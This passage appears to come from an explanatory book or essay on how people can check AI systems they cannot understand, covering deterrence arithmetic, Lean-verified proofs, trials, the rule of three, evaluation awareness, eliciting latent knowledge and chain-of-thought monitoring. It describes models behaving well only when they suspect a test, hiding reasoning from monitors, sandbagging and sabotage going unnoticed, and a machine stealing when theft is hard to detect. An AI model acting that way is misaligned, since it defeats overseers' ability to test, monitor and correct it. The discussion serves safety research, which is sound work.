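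Suppose buying is worth 10 to the machine, stealing without punishment 15, and stealing with punishment −5. If people lose 8 from the theft and would lose 3 by punishing it, they will punish it, and a machine that foresees this will buy. If they would lose 12 by punishing it, the threat isn't credible and the machine will steal. The machine's choice depends on whether people can credibly threaten a penalty, and they don't need to be stronger or cleverer than the machine to do that.

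Thompson then takes away people's defences one at a time. If they can't punish the machine but can move to a rival machine's territory, it has to limit what it takes or lose them. If they can't leave either, a patient machine still has a reason to keep them productive. Suppose they produce 100 a year. The machine can take everything once, after which production stops, or take 40 every year. If it values each year's goods at a fraction δ of the previous year's, the second plan is worth

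40 + 40δ + 40δ² + … = 40 / (1 − δ)

When δ is 0.9, this comes to 400, and the machine does better by letting people live and work. When δ is 0.5, it comes to only 80, and the machine takes everything now.

In the bleakest case, the machine has no lasting interest in people. People can still threaten to produce only what they need to survive, which would leave nothing worth stealing, so the machine has to pay in advance for anything more. Thompson takes this idea from a study of traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't impose credible penalties, they have nowhere else to go, and the machine is short-sighted.

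This usefully corrects the idea that power and bad aims lead automatically to ruin, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Living forever under an autocrat that takes 40% of everything is not a good outcome, and Thompson accepts that people's welfare gets worse at each step. The later cases also assume that people produce something the machine can't get more cheaply without them. If robots on the same land could produce 200 a year, a patient machine would have a reason to replace the people, and their threat to stop working would not deter it.

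Hidden patterns create a further difficulty, because people can only punish a theft that they notice. In the example with the zinc, let *d* be the chance that people detect the theft. Stealing then pays whenever

15(1 − *d*) − 5*d* > 10

which is true if *d* is below 25%. People would have to catch at least one theft in four to keep the machine honest, however willing they were to punish it. They wouldn't move to a rival either if they didn't know they were losing anything. A machine that was only slightly better than people at getting zinc, but much better at hiding how it got it, could escape the penalties that might restrain a far stronger one.

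## Can people check a use they cannot follow?

People may be able to check what a machine has done without following how it did it, just as a shopkeeper can tell that the till is short without knowing who took the money or how. If people can do this, patterns that nobody understands are much less of a threat.

Verifying that a result is right is often much easier than understanding why it is right. For example, it takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works, even if a machine found the numbers by a method nobody can explain.

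### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the strongest form of verification. Lean is a programming language in which a person or a machine can write out a proof so completely that a small, well-studied program can check every step. A reader who trusts that program can accept the proof without following it.

OpenAI used this on a large scale on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 manuscripts with an unreleased model's results on 372 problems (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

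About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which cites OpenAI's repository. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives a lower figure of 127 problems out of 372, or 34%. On either count, most of the results depend on written arguments that a person has to read, and many of the papers are over 100 pages long.

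A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of the manuscripts within a day of their release (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other papers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer call such revisions normal for research at this level in *On mass-produced math* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version contain errors, possibly serious ones.

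OpenAI had already learned how hard it is to judge such proofs by reading them. In February it published attempts at ten research problems set by leading mathematicians. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, it had been confident about one attempt that turned out to be wrong after experts looked at it.

### What a Lean proof leaves open

A Lean proof establishes only the statement as written in Lean, which may not be the statement people care about. For example, mathematicians conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the Lean version accidentally used "whole numbers" instead of "primes", the proof would be trivial (4 is 1 + 3, 6 is 1 + 5) and Lean would accept it. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems. Checking the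 statements is much less work than checking the proofs, since a statement may take a page where its proof takes hundreds, but the checker has to understand the statement.

The proof in Lean may also differ from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, start with a simple theorem, that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof, which claimed that *p*(*x*) equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². (At *x* = 0 this product is −1, while *p* is 1.) They asked the chatbot to write the same argument in Lean. It used the correct product, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. The theorem is true and Lean was right to accept the proof, but a person who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have believed the faulty argument.

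Something similar happened with OpenAI's best-known result, announced in September. OpenAI said its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. When Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code, they found steps that didn't match. In one step, the paper claims to control a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean code requires five, so it proves something weaker. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says the model may have found two different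 proofs.

A Lean proof of the right statement is about the best evidence you can get that a theorem is true, but you still have to read the paper to learn from it. In October OpenAI published a claimed disproof, with a Lean version, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast computers can solve certain puzzles. According to Inc. Russia, three specialists are now studying the disproof, including two of the people who formulated the hypothesis in 1999. Twenty-eight winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, had warned in September that the AI companies' approach could close lines of research without producing understanding.

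Verification of this kind works only for claims that people can state exactly. "This treatment is good for the patient" has no agreed translation into Lean. People can prove, for example, that a program never writes to a certain file, but only if they assume that the hardware behaves as described. A proof based on the circuit diagram would not have applied to Thompson's evolved circuit, because the circuit used physical effects that no diagram showed.

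### Trials of treatments nobody can explain

People have to check most uses by testing the results in the world, which can work well, as medicine shows. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder since 1949. They still disagree about how it works, but they prescribe it because trials show that it is effective.

A trial can show that a treatment works without explaining how, because the researchers assign treatments at random. Suppose a hospital tosses a coin for each of 2,000 patients, and about 1,000 get a new drug while 1,000 get a dummy pill. Age, diet, genes and causes that nobody has thought of should then be about equally common in both groups. Suppose 300 patients relapse on the drug and 400 on the dummy pill. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 21, and would produce one as large as 100 less than once in 100,000 trials. The doctors can conclude that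 the drug helps, even if they don't know how it works.

The hospital in the earlier example could use a trial like this to learn the effects of the drugs that change *v*, but not which result counts as healthy.

A trial detects only harms that appear while it's running, in enough patients to notice. From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors prescribed the hormone diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. A Chicago trial in the early 1950s gave it to about 800 women and found that it didn't work. Nobody noticed the worst harm until 1971, when doctors in Boston linked the drug to a rare vaginal cancer in the patients' daughters, by then teenagers or young women. The cancer affects about one exposed daughter in 1,000. The women in the Chicago trial would have had about 400 daughters, so even if the researchers had followed them all for 20 years, they would most likely have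 found no cases.

The results can also mislead if the machine affects the measurement. Suppose a care home uses a machine to reduce falls and, to save power, lets it choose which rooms the sensors watch. Recorded falls will drop if the machine gives residents more help, but also if it points the sensors at residents who rarely fall. A randomised trial that relied on the same sensors wouldn't reveal the difference. Somebody would have to check for falls without the sensors, for example by counting residents' bruises.

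### The rule of three

A rough rule tells you how much a clean test record is worth when harms are rare. Suppose a machine fails in a proportion *p* of cases. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a single failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Statisticians usually treat a value of *p* as ruled out, at 95% confidence, if it would give this result less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

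*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the highest failure rate that the tests do not rule out is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

If a machine passes 3,000 tests with no failures, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At a million uses a day, that would be 1,000 failures a day. The developers would need three million tests without a failure to bring this limit down to one failure a day. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show this. A pricing program that makes 1,000 errors a day might be tolerable because somebody can refund the customers, but even one error a day might be too many for a machine that controls a power grid.

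The rule assumes the tests are a fair sample of real use. If customers ask for things the testers didn't think of, the limit doesn't apply to those requests. The rule also assumes the machine behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

### When the machine recognises a test

Volkswagen's cars violated the second assumption with simple software. Language models may be able to violate it without anyone programming them to, because tests often look artificial. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness."

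For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, while people scored 0.92. Both models and people spotted tests more easily in transcripts of AI agents at work than in ordinary chats.

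A model that could tell tests from real use with a score of only 0.83 could still hide bad behaviour by behaving well whenever it had the slightest suspicion of a test. Suppose its suspicion follows a bell curve for tests and another of the same width for real use, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.83. It could set its threshold so low that it failed to suspect only one test in 3,000. It would then have a 37% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure, but would misbehave in about 2% of real uses. At a million uses a day, that is 20,000 failures, when the rule of three seemed to allow no more than 1,000.

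This calculation assumes the worst about the model's aims, and it depends on the far ends of the bell curves, where real data may not fit the curves. Needham's team also measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. That doesn't show whether they consider the question unprompted, or behave differently if they do.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model wrote that it might be in a test in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit. The true share could be higher, because this figure counts only the suspicions the model stated. When researchers suppressed the internal representations associated with such suspicions, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some of the tests. So part of its good behaviour seems to have depended on suspecting a test.

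Both measurements concern models from 2025. Later models may well be better at recognising tests, and if their output also mentions this less often, counting such remarks will miss more cases of it. Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by replaying real conversations, but then they have to find harmful behaviour among many ordinary cases.

### Information that nobody can check

People could ask the machine what it knows instead of relying on tests, but they may be unable to check its answer. Paul Christiano, a researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described this problem in *Inaccessible Information* (2020). Suppose developers train a model to predict what Alice will say next by comparing its predictions with what she does say. To predict well, the model may come to represent what Alice is thinking. But if the developers ask it what she is thinking,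 they have no record of her thoughts to compare the answer with. They can reward answers that sound plausible, but the model can learn to give those without reporting what it has worked out about Alice.

Christiano called information accessible if people can check it directly or if a model that has learned to answer checkable questions will also report it truthfully. Next month's bank balance is accessible because people only have to wait to see it. Whether the account's owner really controls the money may not be accessible if somebody has arranged for the records to look right.

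He worried that this would give an advantage to machines with bad aims. A machine that seeks power can act on everything it has learned. People who want a machine's help can reward it only for results they can check, so they never benefit from much of what it has learned. The same problem can arise even when the pattern is translatable. The machine might detect something as ordinary as whether Alice is lying, and people would still have no way to train it to tell them.

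### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of ARC turned this into a technical problem. In their example, a machine guards a diamond in a vault full of locks, sensors and robotic arms. One part of the machine, the predictor, uses the current camera picture to predict what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions. People look at the predicted pictures and choose the actions that seem to keep the diamond safe.

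Suppose one sequence of actions lets a thief take the diamond and stick a photograph of it over the camera lens. The predicted picture shows a diamond, so people approve the actions. But to predict that picture correctly, the predictor probably had to represent the thief and the photograph. ARC calls this latent knowledge, meaning information that a model has but doesn't output.

To get at this knowledge, the developers train another part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal states and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. This could produce a reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge into an honest answer, or one that works out what a person would believe after seeing the picture and gives that as its answer.

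| What happens | What the camera shows | Honest reporter | Reporter that predicts human belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is stolen | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and covers the lens with a photograph | Diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the third case, and people can't label that case correctly in the training data because they don't know the diamond is gone. The same problem arose with the two readings of "healthy", because every past case fitted both.

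If labellers are sometimes fooled, training may even select the wrong reporter. Suppose the developers label 10,000 cases and get 50 wrong because the picture was misleading. The honest reporter differs from those 50 labels and scores 99.5%, while the one that predicts human belief reproduces the mistakes and scores 100%.

Developers could hire better labellers, or give them extra cameras and AI assistants. This would catch the photograph on the lens, but a cleverer trick could still fool the better-equipped people, and a reporter could learn to predict what they would believe. Developers could also favour simpler reporters, in the hope that telling the truth is simpler than modelling a human observer. ARC's team thought this could fail as machines improve. The way people think about vaults would stay about as complicated as before, but an honest reporter has to translate the predictor's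 concepts into human ones, which gets harder as those concepts get stranger.

ARC offered prizes for solutions, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in 2022. None of the proposals solved the problem by ARC's strict standard, which requires a method that works even in the worst case. In practice, training might usually produce the honest reporter. The argument shows only that developers couldn't tell whether it had from the reporter's answers on the training cases.

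### Looking for what a model believes

One way to avoid people's mistakes is to use no human labels at all. Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched inside language models for something that behaves as a belief should. If a model gives a statement a probability *p*⁺ of being true, it should give the opposite statement a probability *p*⁻ that brings the total to 1. They looked for a direction in the activations that makes this sum as small as possible:

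[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻]²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when either probability is zero, which stops the method from rating every answer 50–50. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the answers read off this direction were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

But truth isn't the only thing that satisfies the formula. Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, added the opinion of a fictional character, Alice, to the questions. Alice's opinion of a statement is also the opposite of her opinion of its denial, and the method often found her opinion instead of the truth, as ARC's second reporter would.

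Methods that use some labels have done better. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the question. They then fitted a simple detector to the models' activations on questions without the name, where the models were truthful, and tested it on questions with the name. The detector closed 89% of the gap between the untruthful cases and the truthful ones, and 75% on questions harder than those it had learned from. So the models still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one, and the researchers could read it out. But the researchers knew the right answers and had created the dishonesty themselves with a simple rule. Nobody knows how well such detectors work on knowledge that no person has.

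### Reading the machine's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and for now this text, called the chain of thought, is an easier place to look. METR relied on it to establish the motive for the Hugging Face attack.

Pachocki calls monitoring this reasoning OpenAI's main bet for checking whether its training methods work. The company rewards the results of the reasoning but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. A model punished for suspicious thoughts could learn to stop writing them down while continuing the behaviour. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called this way of monitoring valuable but "fragile", Gizmodo reported.

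By September 2026, people's ability to monitor models through their written reasoning was visibly weakening. The system card for GPT-6 Astra reports "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model this way, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. A model that can control its written reasoning can more easily leave out anything that would expose it, and a measure of that control rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra, according to Forkast.

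OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages in innocent-looking text, so the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also stresses that these results come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring.

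On more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flags depend partly on reading the model's reasoning, a model that hid its motives better would also get fewer flags.

Pachocki names three causes of the decline. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise much of this tool use and messaging, so they can't keep the reasoning entirely free of supervision. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, stronger models can do more without writing anything down, so there is less to read.

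Astra's design may add to the third problem in later models. It reportedly uses a looped architecture, in which the model passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so it can do more computation between words. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until people can't read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

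Pachocki thinks better training could keep the reasoning readable, once researchers understand how different rewards and ways of using computing power affect it. He also wants to combine it with monitors that have direct access to the network's internal states. The vault problem would recur here, because somebody has to train the monitors on cases where the answer is known. He expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for AI progress in general. That would be sensible if companies wait for that confidence, but a company that doesn't wait would get ahead.

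### Controlling a state without knowing what it means

All of these methods look for something that people can name, such as a lie, a motive or a missing diamond. Pierucci and colleagues point out that such monitors can cover only the risks people have thought to define. If a model uses distinctions that people have no concept for, the monitors may miss them.

They propose to separate identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers would first find a recurring internal state and give it a label such as "state 4,117". They would learn to detect it, then strengthen or remove it and measure how the model's behaviour changes. They could do all this without saying what the state represents. Researchers already do much the same with states they can name. Arditi and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations that goes with refusing requests. Removing it made the model refuse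 much less, and adding it made the model refuse more.

A state could serve as an alarm even if nobody knows what it means. Suppose a model handles a million requests a day, and ten of them end in harm. State 4,117 is active in five of those ten and in 100 of the harmless ones. If the developers blocked all 105 requests, they would prevent half the harm and turn away one harmless request in 10,000. This is a good trade-off, and doctors accept similar ones when they act on a blood marker that nobody can explain.

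The alarm works only because people had recognised the harm in some earlier cases and could see which state was linked to it. If the harm is delayed, or hidden well enough that nobody records it, no state will appear linked to it. A state might also be linked to harm in the cases studied but to something else later, as the metal markers on the X-rays were linked to pneumonia.

Removing the state is riskier than blocking requests. The researchers can measure what the removal does in the situations they test, but they have little basis for predicting its effects elsewhere because they don't know what the state means. If the model passes 3,000 tests after the change, the rule of three still applies. The model may also find another route to the same behaviour. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) found that when one layer of a language model was disabled, later layers often made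 up for part of the loss.

The most useful alarm might be one that stops the model whenever an internal state occurs that developers did not record during testing. This would catch some cases in which the model behaves differently after testing, including cases that no person could describe. But many new states in real use would be harmless, and a model that stopped for every one would hardly ever finish a job, so developers would have to decide which to ignore.
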